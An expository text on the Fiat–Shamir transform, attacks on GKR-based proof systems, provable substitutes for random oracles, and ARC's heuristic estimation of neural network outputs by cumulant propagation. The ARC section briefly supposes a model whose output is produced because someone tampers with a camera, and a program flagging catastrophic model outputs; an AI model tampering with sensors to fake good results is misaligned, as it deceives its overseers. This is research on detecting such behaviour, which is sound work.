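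### Polyhedra's patch and other defences

A company called Polyhedra offers a version of the attacked system under the name Expander. Khovratovich and colleagues told the company about the attack before posting their paper, and Polyhedra quickly released a patch along the lines they had suggested.

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest ensuring that the circuits in use are too weak to compute the hash function. A designer can make the hash function deeper, for instance by applying it repeatedly, or make the circuits shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. GKR normally requires no such commitments. This is one of its main attractions, but it also lets a cheater run the hash function inside the circuit without committing to the steps. They know of no attack on a system with these protections, but they call its security an open question.

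Arnon and Yogev consider a harder hash function highly impractical as a general remedy, because the verifier has to compute the hash too. If the hash takes more work than the circuit, checking a proof takes more work than the computation it was supposed to save. They propose adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes its commitment to obtain the puzzle, solves it, and includes the solution in the input to the hash that gives the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes longer than running the circuit, so the circuit can't compute the challenge on its own, but the verifier can check a solution quickly.

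Arnon and Yogev's puzzle makes the solver build a large hash tree and open randomly chosen leaves, so a solver who skips a good part of the work is almost always caught. A puzzle like Bitcoin's would be too weak because a lucky first guess can solve it. If the average solution takes a million attempts, a single guess succeeds with probability one in a million, which is far too high here. Arnon and Yogev prove that their method is secure for suitable three-message protocols even when circuits can query the random oracle. GKR has many more messages, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although the known attack on it would no longer work directly.

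### How dangerous is the attack?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the result exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to any practical attack. He thought it extended a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations", and that extending it to natural situations would be a completely different matter. He also thought it ruled out general proofs of security for the Fiat–Shamir transform.

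In a July 2025 Quanta Magazine article, Canetti called it "probably a pretty serious attack". He noted that programmers often modify code to run on a different operating system and that complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip the malicious part in unnoticed. Yogev said he believed someone could easily use the attack to steal money. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more worried in the near term about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir programs. He thought users were unlikely to choose a program with the malicious part, because other programs would probably be more efficient, but he still wanted researchers to establish how dangerous the attack is.

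Schneier's description fits the circuit much better than the proof system. Nobody designed GKR to fail, and such a system is supposed to be sound for every circuit it accepts, including strange ones. The practical danger depends on who writes the circuits. A cheater has little opportunity if a blockchain's developers write one simple circuit, publish it and have it reviewed. But Canetti's scenario is realistic if customers can submit their own programs, or if a large circuit passes through several parties before use. Neither side cited an actual theft.

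The attack also doesn't carry over to Fiat–Shamir signatures such as EdDSA, because a signer proves knowledge of one secret number, and the statement being proved cannot include a program that computes the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues likewise contrast the identification schemes for which Fiat and Shamir devised their transform with modern systems that prove arbitrary computations.

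### Work in 2026

Researchers have since looked for other attacks on these systems. *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols* (Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan, 2026) describes an attempt to exploit Poseidon's algebraic structure. The researchers wrote a verifier's checks and a weakened version of Poseidon as one system of polynomial equations, so that a solution would give a forged proof. They tried to solve these systems with Gröbner bases, a standard algebraic method, but found no solutions for random instances and obtained no meaningful forgeries, even with heavily weakened versions of Poseidon.

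That is mildly reassuring about Poseidon itself, though the computations also ran into bottlenecks, and a better method might succeed. The attack on GKR is unaffected, because it runs the hash function as intended and would work just as well with a function that has no algebraic weakness.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the GKR attack to another class of proof systems. In many modern systems, users write an ordinary program rather than a circuit, and the system converts it into a list of equations. In each equation, the product of two weighted sums of variables equals a third weighted sum. Cryptographers call this format R1CS. The prover then shows that the equations have a solution.

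The weakness arises when the first challenge comes from a hash of the program instead of the equations. Although the program determines the equations, if the conversion is expressive enough, a cheater who controls the program can prepare an accepting proof before the equations are fixed and have the program generate equations to match. Fenzi shows that variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable.

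This makes it harder to dismiss the GKR attack as a peculiarity of one protocol. Fenzi notes that in current systems the program often comes from a potential adversary, which bears on Schneier's objection that the situation is contrived. The abstract attack still requires a malicious program, but in such systems an adversary can supply one through normal use.

Fenzi also gives a provable repair for this class, which is to have the system derive the first challenge from the generated equations. A false proof is then possible only if the underlying protocol already allows one for equations that no program has generated.

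## What have cryptographers put in place of the assumption?

Fenzi's repair protects one class of proof systems, while other cryptographers have worked on the random-oracle assumption itself. Some replace it with a precise property that a real hash function could have, and try to build a function that provably has it. Others keep an ideal function but give the adversary abilities it would have against a real one, so that fewer unsafe schemes can be proved secure.

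### Avoiding the one bad challenge

To cheat in a Fiat–Shamir proof, a prover has to find a commitment that hashes to a challenge it can answer. In some protocols, each commitment has at most one such challenge.

Blum's protocol, for example, lets a prover convince a verifier that a graph (a set of points joined by links) contains a tour that visits every point once and returns to the start, without revealing the tour. The prover shuffles the names of the points, then commits to the shuffle and to the shuffled graph. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the prover reveals everything, and the verifier checks the shuffle. On tails, the prover reveals only the links of the tour. If the graph has no tour, neither does a correctly shuffled copy, so the prover can prepare for heads or tails but not both. When the parties run the protocol 256 times in parallel, the coin tosses form one of $2^{256}$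 possible challenges, and a cheater can answer at most one of them.

Let $x$ be the commitments and $f(x)$ this one bad challenge. If the prover commits by encrypting, anyone with the decryption key can compute $f(x)$ by checking each shuffle. The transform is sound if nobody can efficiently find an $x$ with $h(x)=f(x)$. This condition is correlation intractability for a single simple relation.

*Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge and Correlation Intractability from Circular-Secure FHE* (Canetti, Lombardi and Wichs, 2018) builds such a function from fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In outline, the hash function's public seed is an encryption of a program $C$. To hash $x$, a user runs $C$ on $x$ under encryption. The digest is the resulting ciphertext, which decrypts to the bit $C(x)$. In actual use, $C$ is a dummy program that always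 outputs 0.

The proof considers what would happen if the seed contained a different program, which decrypts the string $f(x)$ and flips the resulting bit:

$$C(x) = 1-\mathrm{Dec}(f(x)).$$

If some $x$ had $h(x)=f(x)$, decrypting both sides would give $1-\mathrm{Dec}(f(x)) = \mathrm{Dec}(f(x))$, which is impossible for a bit. So no bad $x$ exists when the seed contains this program. An attacker who could find one when the seed contains the dummy program could therefore tell the two seeds apart, which the encryption is supposed to prevent. The function $f$ appears only in the proof. Users only need to make the seed long enough to hold a program as large as the one used there.

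The replacement program is hidden in a ciphertext and contains that ciphertext's decryption key, so the proof has to assume that the encryption stays secure when it encrypts its own key. Peikert and Shiehian (2019) removed this assumption in *Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning With Errors*. The learning-with-errors problem (LWE) is to recover secret numbers from many random linear equations modulo some $q$, when each right-hand side is off by a small random error. Gaussian elimination would solve the equations quickly without the errors, but the errors make the problem as hard on average as certain lattice problems are in the worst case.

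Peikert and Shiehian first built a hash function for bad challenges that a shallow circuit can compute. Finding an input that hashes to its bad challenge would mean solving a random system of linear equations in small numbers, a problem at least as hard as LWE. Decryption needs only a shallow circuit, so they could then use homomorphic encryption to handle bad challenges computed by any circuit of bounded size. This gave the first non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs for every NP statement from LWE alone.

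The provable hash functions also answered an old question, whether a well-known 1986 protocol for graph colouring is zero-knowledge when it is run many times in parallel. *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021) showed that it isn't, assuming LWE is hard. The proof uses a connection between Fiat–Shamir and zero-knowledge. If Fiat–Shamir is sound for a protocol with some hash function, nobody can fake a conversation in which the challenges are hashes. A verifier that chooses its challenges by hashing therefore gets a transcript it couldn't have produced alone, so the protocol isn't zero-knowledge.

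### Proofs and arguments

These hash functions mostly work for protocols called proofs, in which even a cheater with unlimited computing power almost always fails. Protocols called arguments offer this protection only against efficient cheaters. An unlimited cheater may be able to answer every challenge in an argument, so there is no short list of bad challenges for the hash function to avoid. Schnorr's protocol has this problem because every public key has a discrete logarithm, which an unlimited prover can find.

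GKR without a secret witness is a proof. *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) lists it among the protocols for which researchers have found suitable hash functions. The system attacked in 2025 adds a short commitment to a witness, which makes it an argument.

Goldwasser and Kalai's counterexample had already shown that no hash function makes Fiat–Shamir sound for every argument. Chen, Chen and colleagues found the same limit for far weaker attackers, such as circuits with a fixed number of layers. Assuming that suitable collision-resistant functions exist, there is an argument that loses its soundness with every hash function such circuits can compute. For proofs, they built a correlation-intractable function that relies only on an assumption about what shallow circuits cannot compute, instead of on LWE. It covers only bad challenges given by constant-degree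 polynomials, and it protects only against shallow attackers.

In June 2026, Ganesh and Weiss extended provable Fiat–Shamir to some many-round protocols in which the prover writes long messages and the verifier reads only parts of them (*Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs*). Their theorem requires "doom checkability", meaning that someone can efficiently tell whether a partial conversation is bound to end in rejection. They showed that one established family of protocols has this property.

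Nobody has built a single family of functions that is correlation intractable for all sparse relations from well-understood assumptions. A relation is sparse if it pairs each input with only a negligible fraction of outputs. Ilango and Lombardi (2025), in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity*, explain that the problem is hard even for relations that can be checked efficiently, because the function has to run within a fixed time limit yet resist relations that take longer to check. They let the seed be longer than the input, so the simple counterexample of hashing the seed doesn't apply. They showed that such a family exists if LWE is hard and if, for each of these relations, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a certain search problem. It's still unknown whether these search problems are that hard.

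The provable functions are also inefficient. Zhandry observes in *Augmented Random Oracles* (2022) that hash functions built to have specific random-oracle properties are nearly always far slower than SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, and sometimes entirely impractical. Peikert and Shiehian's function also needs a seed that grows with the amount of work it takes to compute the bad challenge.

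### Universal computational extractors

In 2013 Bellare, Hoang and Keelveedhi proposed a broader property that would justify many uses of random oracles at once. They called a hash function with this property a universal computational extractor (UCE). The definition splits the attacker into a *source* and a *distinguisher*. The source queries either the hash function, with a random seed it doesn't know, or a random oracle. It then sends a message to the distinguisher, which also receives the seed and has to tell which of the two the source queried.

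The distinguisher could easily tell the hash function from a random oracle if the source sent it an input and the matching digest. The definition therefore allows a source only if its message doesn't help any efficient algorithm find one of the source's queries. Bellare and his co-authors suggested that designers could assume that practical functions such as HMAC with SHA-256 meet this definition.

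Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach soon showed that no hash function has the property if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. Suppose the seed has 256 bits. The source picks a random $x$, obtains a 512-bit output $y$ for it, and sends the distinguisher a scrambled program that takes a seed, hashes $x$ with it, and outputs 1 if the result is $y$. The distinguisher runs this program on the real seed. The program outputs 1 if the source was using the hash function.

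If the source was using a random oracle, the probability that any seed at all gives $y$ is at most

$$2^{256}\cdot 2^{-512} = 2^{-256}.$$

The program then almost certainly outputs 0 on every seed, so nobody can efficiently distinguish it from a scrambled program that always outputs 0 and doesn't contain $x$. The message therefore hides $x$, and the definition allows the source. Like the other attacks, this one relies on no property of the hash function except that it has code.

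Bellare, Hoang and Keelveedhi responded by narrowing the definition. In one version, even an algorithm with unlimited time must be unable to find the source's queries. Such an algorithm could unscramble the program and read off $x$, so this source no longer qualifies. The narrower assumption justifies fewer schemes, and nobody has proved that SHA-256 satisfies it.

A hash function may be unable to have two properties at once, even if each is achievable separately. Zhandry gives an example of two such properties, both of which a random oracle has. The first is that for every seed, the digest of a random input is hard to guess. The second is that nobody can recover $x$ from its digest, even with a hint that doesn't by itself reveal $x$. Consider a strongly obfuscated program that outputs $x$ when given a seed and the digest of $x$ under that seed. If digests are hard to guess, the program alone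 doesn't reveal $x$, so it counts as such a hint. But someone who also has the digest can use the program to obtain $x$, so the second property fails. If obfuscation of this strength exists, no function has both properties, and so the existence of a slow function with some useful property is no evidence that SHA-256 has that property too.

### When a very simple hash function is enough

A few protocols need almost nothing from the hash function. *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?* (Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, 2020) proved this for an identification scheme by Lyubashevsky, an ancestor of ML-DSA. The public key is a random matrix $A$ and the matrix $T=AS$, where $S$ is a secret matrix with small entries. All arithmetic is modulo $q$. The prover picks a vector $r$ with small entries and sends $a=Ar$. After receiving a challenge $c$ with small entries, it answers $z=r+Sc$.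 The verifier checks that $z$ is small and that $Az=a+Tc$.

For the hash function, Chen, Lombardi and colleagues used the binary digits of $a$. The number 13, for instance, becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. A fixed matrix $G$ turns the digits back into numbers, so $a=Gc$, and an accepted proof satisfies

$$Az = (G+T)\,c.$$

A forger therefore has to find a solution in small numbers to a random-looking system of linear equations, which is a standard hard problem. The hash function is trivial to invert, and the difficulty comes entirely from the protocol.

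They also proved Schnorr signatures on short messages secure with the challenge $a+m+k$ modulo the group's size, where $k$ is a random public constant. The proof assumes an ideal group, in which the attacker sees elements only as random labels. It therefore replaces the random oracle with another idealization, whose record Koblitz and Menezes consider worse. Chen, Lombardi and colleagues analysed two protocols with ideal groups and found attacks on one of them when it used a real group instead.

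Simple hash functions fail for protocols like Blum's. A cheater can prepare two commitments for each copy of the protocol, one that lets it answer heads and one that lets it answer tails. If the hash function is linear, the cheater can easily solve $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknown bits to find a choice of commitments whose hash matches the answers it prepared. Chen, Lombardi and colleagues showed more generally that for a large class of such protocols, any suitable hash function must be hard to invert in some sense, however hard the problems underlying the protocol are.

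### Exposing the structure of the hash function

A designer can make the ideal hash function more realistic instead of proving something about a real one. SHA-256 processes a message block by block, applying a small step called a compression function to each. In 2004 Maurer, Renner and Holenstein introduced *indifferentiability*, a test of whether such a construction is sound when the compression function is ideal. The attacker in this test can query both the whole hash function and the compression function.

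A construction passes if an efficient simulator with access to a random oracle can produce answers for the compression function that are consistent with the oracle's outputs. An attack on a scheme that uses the construction can then be turned into an attack on the same scheme with a random oracle, so for most security definitions the random-oracle proof also applies to the scheme with the construction.

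The plain iterated design fails because of length extension, the weakness that Bellare and Rogaway noted in MD5. An attacker asks for the digest $d$ of a message $M$, then queries the compression function on $d$ and a new block $B$. In the real construction, the result is the digest of $M$ followed by $B$. The simulator receives only $d$ and $B$ and can't recover $M$, so it can't query the oracle on $M$ followed by $B$ to get the matching answer. Dropping part of the final output prevents this attack, and later designs such as SHA-3 have indifferentiability proofs.

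Zhandry mentions another failure that such an analysis exposes. To encrypt $m$ with a secret key $k$, a sender picks a random $r$ and transmits $r$ together with $O(k,r)\oplus m$. With a random oracle, this is safe even if the message is the key itself. A common kind of compression function, Davies–Meyer, computes $E_r(k)\oplus k$, where $E_r$ is a block cipher with key $r$. Encrypting $k$ then gives

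$$E_r(k)\oplus k\oplus k = E_r(k),$$

and anybody who sees $r$ can decrypt this to get $k$. Zhandry recommends treating a failure of this kind as a weakness in the hash function, because using an indifferentiable one seems to solve the problem.

In 2011 Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton found a limit to the indifferentiability approach. Suppose a storage company must show that it still has a file $F$ by answering a random challenge $C$ with the hash of $F$ followed by $C$. The company needs the file if the hash is a random oracle, but with an iterated hash function it can process $F$ once, keep a few dozen bytes of internal state, delete $F$ and still answer, even if the construction is indifferentiable. The usual theorem doesn't apply because the attacker would have to run a simulator that remembers earlier queries, and in this setting the attacker can carry only a little information from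 one stage to the next. Security definitions with several such stages need a separate analysis.

Indifferentiability slows hashing only slightly, but its proofs still assume an ideal compression function. It also doesn't help with uninstantiable schemes, which are insecure no matter which hash function is used.

### Attackers who prepare in advance or use quantum computers

Real hash functions are fixed and public, so an attacker can study one for years before choosing a target. The ordinary random oracle model leaves out this preparation. In *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity*, Coretti, Dodis and colleagues (2019) studied a model in which the attacker first sees the oracle's entire table, with unlimited time, and stores $S$ bits of information about it. The attacker then makes $T$ queries to the oracle during the attack.

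Precomputation changes the security estimates for even the simplest uses of a random oracle. In the ordinary model, an attacker who makes $T$ queries to a random oracle on $N$ inputs can invert it with probability about $T/N$. With precomputed tables, Hellman's method inverts it with constant probability using storage and time of about $N^{2/3}$. For $N=2^{90}$, that is about $2^{60}$ of each, whereas $2^{60}$ queries without precomputation succeed with probability about one in a billion.

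The stored information also invalidates most of the proof techniques described earlier. The solver can't fill in the table lazily or choose convenient answers, because these may contradict what the attacker has stored. The attacker may also know something about a value without querying it. Unruh had proposed replacing the stored information with a simpler restriction, in which the attacker fixes the oracle at $P$ points and all other answers stay random. Coretti and colleagues lowered the bound on the error of this replacement from about $\sqrt{ST/P}$ to about $ST/P$. Dodis and others had already shown that no smaller bound is possible in general. With $S=2^{40}$, $T=2^{60}$ and $P=2^{120}$, the bound falls from roughly one in a thousand to one in a million.

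They also proved that adding a public random prefix, called a salt, to every query defeats this kind of preparation if the attacker learns the salt only after preparing. However, the theorem treats the hash function as a single ideal object. For a salted iterated function with $m$-bit digests, they found an attack using precomputation that finds collisions with a circuit of size about $2^{m/3}$, instead of the usual $2^{m/2}$. For 256-bit digests, that is about $2^{85}$ instead of $2^{128}$.

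In the quantum random oracle model, the adversary can query the oracle on a superposition of many inputs at once, because a quantum computer could run SHA-256's code that way. Finding an input with a given 256-bit digest then takes about $2^{128}$ queries instead of $2^{256}$. A solver can't simply list the adversary's queries, because reading a quantum query generally disturbs it.

In 2019 researchers found ways around this for Fiat–Shamir. In one of them, the solver measures one randomly chosen query and changes the oracle's answer on that input from then on. This gives a looser guarantee, because the solver's chance of success falls by a factor of around $q^2$ for an adversary that makes $q$ queries, or about $2^{120}$ for $2^{60}$ queries. Security proofs for the new post-quantum standards have to account for such losses or use tighter arguments.

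### Giving the oracle something like code

Uninstantiable schemes fail because a program can contain the code of a real hash function, which neither stored information nor quantum queries capture. Zhandry added a second oracle $M$ to represent tools that work on code, such as obfuscators and proof systems. $M$ can query the random oracle $O$, so a program given to $M$ can include the instruction "query $O$ here" in place of the hash function's code. The designer's own scheme uses only $O$, but the adversary and any building block the scheme uses can query both oracles. A proof has to hold for every $M$ that makes a reasonable number of queries and that an efficient algorithm can imitate.

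Deterministic encryption is an example. An ordinary encryption scheme uses random coins, so encrypting the same message twice gives different ciphertexts. To let a database search encrypted records, a designer can instead compute the coins as $O(s,m)$, where $m$ is the message and $s$ is a public random string, so that equal messages give equal ciphertexts. If the original scheme is secure, the deterministic one is secure in the ordinary random oracle model for messages that are hard to guess.

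The known counterexample uses an encryption scheme that attaches an obfuscated program to every ciphertext. The program takes the code of a function $f$, checks whether $f$ maps the message $m$ to the coins used for that ciphertext, and if so outputs $m$. With truly random coins, nobody can supply such an $f$. When the coins are a real hash of $s$ and $m$, the attacker supplies the code of the hash function with $s$ filled in and gets the message. Zhandry's model allows the same attack, because the attacker can give $M$ a program that queries $O$ in place of the hash function's code. The unsafe construction therefore cannot be proved secure in the augmented model.

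Zhandry proved that deterministic encryption is secure in the augmented model when it is built from a stronger kind of scheme, called lossy encryption. Lossy encryption has fake public keys that nobody can efficiently tell from real ones. A ciphertext made with a fake key contains almost no information about the message, so it can't include a program that outputs the message. Zhandry also notes that a proof without any ideal function is probably impossible.

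In Zhandry's model, as before, the Fiat–Shamir transform is sound for proofs but not for arguments in general. The Fujisaki–Okamoto transform fails in this model even with lossy encryption, so Zhandry proposed a different scheme for the same purpose. This failure, like the earlier result on the transform, is not an attack on ML-KEM.

Zhandry argues that his model captures all known uninstantiability results, but only when the designer describes every cryptographic component as a replaceable building block. If a scheme has no such components, the adversary can imitate $M$ itself, so the augmented model is equivalent to the ordinary one for most security definitions. Someone could therefore take a known counterexample, write out its contrived encryption scheme in full instead of treating it as a building block, and get a scheme that is secure in the augmented model but insecure with every real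 hash function. Zhandry calls a suitable description "fully abstracted" but doesn't define the term, much as Bellare and Rogaway didn't define "independent".

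## What do heuristic arguments about a network treat as independent?

A cryptographer who uses a random oracle replaces the whole hash function with a random one and proves theorems about the replacement. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, instead keep the network they are studying. They calculate its average behaviour from its weights, one step at a time, and presume that quantities are independent only when they know nothing about how those quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues set out this programme at ARC in 2022.

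### Failures too rare to sample

Researchers usually study how a network behaves by running it on many inputs and counting the results, but this works badly for rare failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical program that flags a model's catastrophic outputs. Developers could train the model to make flagged outputs less likely, but they would first have to estimate how likely such outputs are.

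Suppose the program flags an output only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a flag is then $10^{-18}$, so seeing one would take about $10^{18}$ random samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

This saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of a flag would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

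Samples also reveal little about why a network gives an answer. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face, either because a smiling person will be in the room or because somebody will tamper with the camera. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the researchers hope to tell the cases apart by analysing how the model produced it.

For these reasons ARC wants *deductive* estimates, which follow from a network's structure. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output over $2^n$ inputs is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tried. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A deductive estimator would return $100/2^n$, which counts the hundred known outputs and keeps 0 as the average for the rest. Its estimate would move to 1 only after it was given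 an explanation of why the network keeps returning 1.

Christiano and colleagues accept that samples are more convincing evidence in a case like this, since they remain valid even if someone overlooks a correlation. But sampling gives the same answer for a scrambled program that nobody understands, so it doesn't help find the structure behind the result.

### What an estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and reports that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the proof does not settle the question. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, and always returns a number, written $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$. If the set is empty, it returns a default guess. It takes a set because different people may point out reasons for higher or lower estimates, and the estimator should combine them.

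Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of $aX+bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
- If someone can prove that $X \ge 0$, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
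- If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason" precisely. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

Even the second property, linearity, rules out some natural estimators. One example is the estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two bits $A$ and $B$. The best proven bounds on $AB$ are then 0 and 1, so its estimate is $\tfrac12$, and so are the estimates of $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These four estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1, so the estimator is not linear.

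The list doesn't require each new argument to improve the estimate. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, with a default estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that $A=1$ should raise the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the sum is $-1$ and the correct proof has made the estimate worse. Someone can therefore bias the estimate by revealing only the values that point one way, and letting an opponent reveal values in reply does not always correct it. Unlike a valid proof, which is safe to accept from anybody, a heuristic estimate also depends on how people chose the arguments.

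ARC later set a more concrete target, conjecturing that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets a deductive estimator match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC gives the network a second, random input that determines which average the estimator has to find. No short explanation can list the answers for all of these inputs.

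### Two gates with a shared input

The simplest way to estimate the output of a circuit is to go through it gate by gate and treat the inputs of every gate as independent. An AND gate whose inputs are 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$ then outputs 1 with probability $pq$. An OR gate outputs 1 with probability $1-(1-p)(1-q)$, and an XOR gate with probability $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. Christiano and colleagues treated SHA-256 this way.

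They illustrate the possible error with a circuit that has three fair input bits and ends in an XOR of two AND gates. The circuit below gives the same numbers.

1. One gate computes $s = z_1 \oplus z_3$, which is 1 with probability $\tfrac12$.
2. Two OR gates compute $z_1 \lor z_2$ and $z_2 \lor z_3$, which are each 1 with probability $\tfrac34$.
3. Two AND gates combine $s$ with each of these. Assuming independence, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac38$.
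4. The last gate takes the XOR of the two AND gates, for which the estimate is
$$\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac58+\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac38=\tfrac{30}{64}.$$

Trying all eight inputs shows that the circuit outputs 1 only on $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so the true probability is $\tfrac28$, or $\tfrac{16}{64}$. The estimate is almost twice that.

The estimate for each AND gate is correct, so the whole error comes from the last step. Both AND gates take $s$ as an input, so they tend to be 1 together. Independence predicts that both are 1 with probability $\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac38=\tfrac{9}{64}$, but this happens on two of the eight inputs. An argument that points this out corrects the answer. The XOR is 1 when exactly one of the gates is 1, which has probability

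$$\tfrac38+\tfrac38-2\cdot\tfrac28=\tfrac28.$$

### Two neurons with the same input

Networks reuse values in the same way. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed activation function, often relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose $z$ is a standard normal variable (a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and two neurons receive it with weights $1$ and $-1$. Their outputs are $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-z)$.

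At least one of the two outputs is always 0, so their product is always 0. Each output averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.399$, so treating them as independent would give an average product of $1/(2\pi)\approx 0.159$.

An error like this can spread to later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. The difference is $z$ itself, which has variance 1. Each output has a variance of about 0.341, so treating them as independent gives a variance of only 0.682 for the difference. If we treat the difference as normal with this variance and apply relu again, we get an average of 0.329, which is 17% below the correct value of 0.399.

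### Tracking covariances

The covariance of two quantities is the amount by which the average of their product differs from the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The presumption of independence sets the covariance between two quantities to zero. Covariance propagation instead calculates the covariance for every pair of quantities and carries it forward through the computation.

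For two standard normal inputs $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ with covariance $\rho$, a formula used by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathrm{relu}(Z_1),\mathrm{relu}(Z_2)\big)=\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\cdots$$

The formula assumes that the inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. This holds for $z$ and $-z$, whose covariance is $-1$. The terms are then $-0.25$, $0.080$, $0.007$ and so on, and they add up to $-0.159$. Adding this to the original estimate of 0.159 gives the correct average, 0.

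Stopping the series early can give an impossible estimate. With only the first term, the estimate of the product is $0.159-0.25=-0.091$, even though neither factor is ever negative. These two neurons are an extreme case, because their inputs determine each other completely. In a random network with $n$ neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.06 for $n=256$, so the later terms are tiny. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink this way, so Wu and colleagues calculate variances, and higher-order terms in which a neuron appears more than once, separately and more exactly.

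### Relations among three or more quantities

Covariances can miss relations among three quantities. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the results of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Z=XY$. Each of the three averages 0, and any two are independent, so the covariance between any two is 0. A calculation that uses only averages and covariances therefore predicts that $XYZ$ averages 0, but $XYZ=(XY)^2$, which always equals 1.

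The missing part is the third cumulant, written $\kappa(X,Y,Z)$. It is whatever remains of the average of a triple product after accounting for averages and pairs:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[XYZ]={}&\mathbb{E}[X]\mathbb{E}[Y]\mathbb{E}[Z]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\mathbb{E}[Z]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)\mathbb{E}[Y]\\&+\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)\mathbb{E}[X]+\kappa(X,Y,Z).\end{aligned}$$

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. The average is the first cumulant and the covariance is the second. For jointly Gaussian quantities, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero.

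Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order $K$ and treats the rest as zero. With $K=1$, it treats all quantities as independent. With $K=2$, it allows for relations between pairs but treats three quantities as having no relation beyond what their pairs imply. With $K=3$, it allows for relations among three quantities but treats four as having no relation beyond what the smaller groups imply, and so on. Whatever the value of $K$, it can miss a relation among more than $K$ quantities. For example, if $W$ is a third fair coin and $V=XYW$, any three of $X$, $Y$, $W$ and $V$ are independent, but the product of all four is always 1.

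Wu and colleagues apply the method to a particular network with given weights and average over random inputs. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, so each has variance 1 and all other cumulants are zero.
2. At each weight matrix, the method combines the cumulants of the previous layer. This step needs no new presumption, because the cumulants of weighted sums follow exactly from the cumulants of the terms.
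3. At each activation function, it estimates the new cumulants from the old ones with a longer version of the series above. It cuts the series short and leaves out most cumulants above order $K$.
4. At the end, it returns the estimated average of each output.

No input passes through the network. The amount of computation rises steeply with $K$, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4 billion fourth-order ones, if we count every ordering of the neurons separately.

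Wu and colleagues prove their guarantees for wide networks with random weights, where high-order cumulants tend to be small. ARC doesn't expect the method to work for arbitrary weights, not even in a network with one hidden layer and an adversarially chosen final layer. The largest cumulants there may be of high order, in which case the method discards them.

### How an estimate can become a negative probability

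In the 2022 version of cumulant propagation, an argument is a list of the cumulants to track. Christiano and colleagues call this list advice. The estimator calculates the listed cumulants and sets all others to zero, so it doesn't have to track every cumulant up to a given order. This saves a lot of computation if only a few correlations are important, but the zeros may contradict the values that the estimator calculates.

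Take three fair bits $A$, $B$ and $C$, again recorded as $\pm1$. Suppose $A$ agrees with $B$ 95% of the time, and $B$ agrees with $C$ 95% of the time. Both covariances are then 0.9. If the advice leaves out the pair $A$ and $C$, the estimator sets their covariance to 0, as if they agreed only half the time. The probability that $B$ differs from both of the others is

$$\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[AB]-\mathbb{E}[BC]+\mathbb{E}[AC]}{4}=\frac{1-0.9-0.9+0}{4}=-0.2.$$

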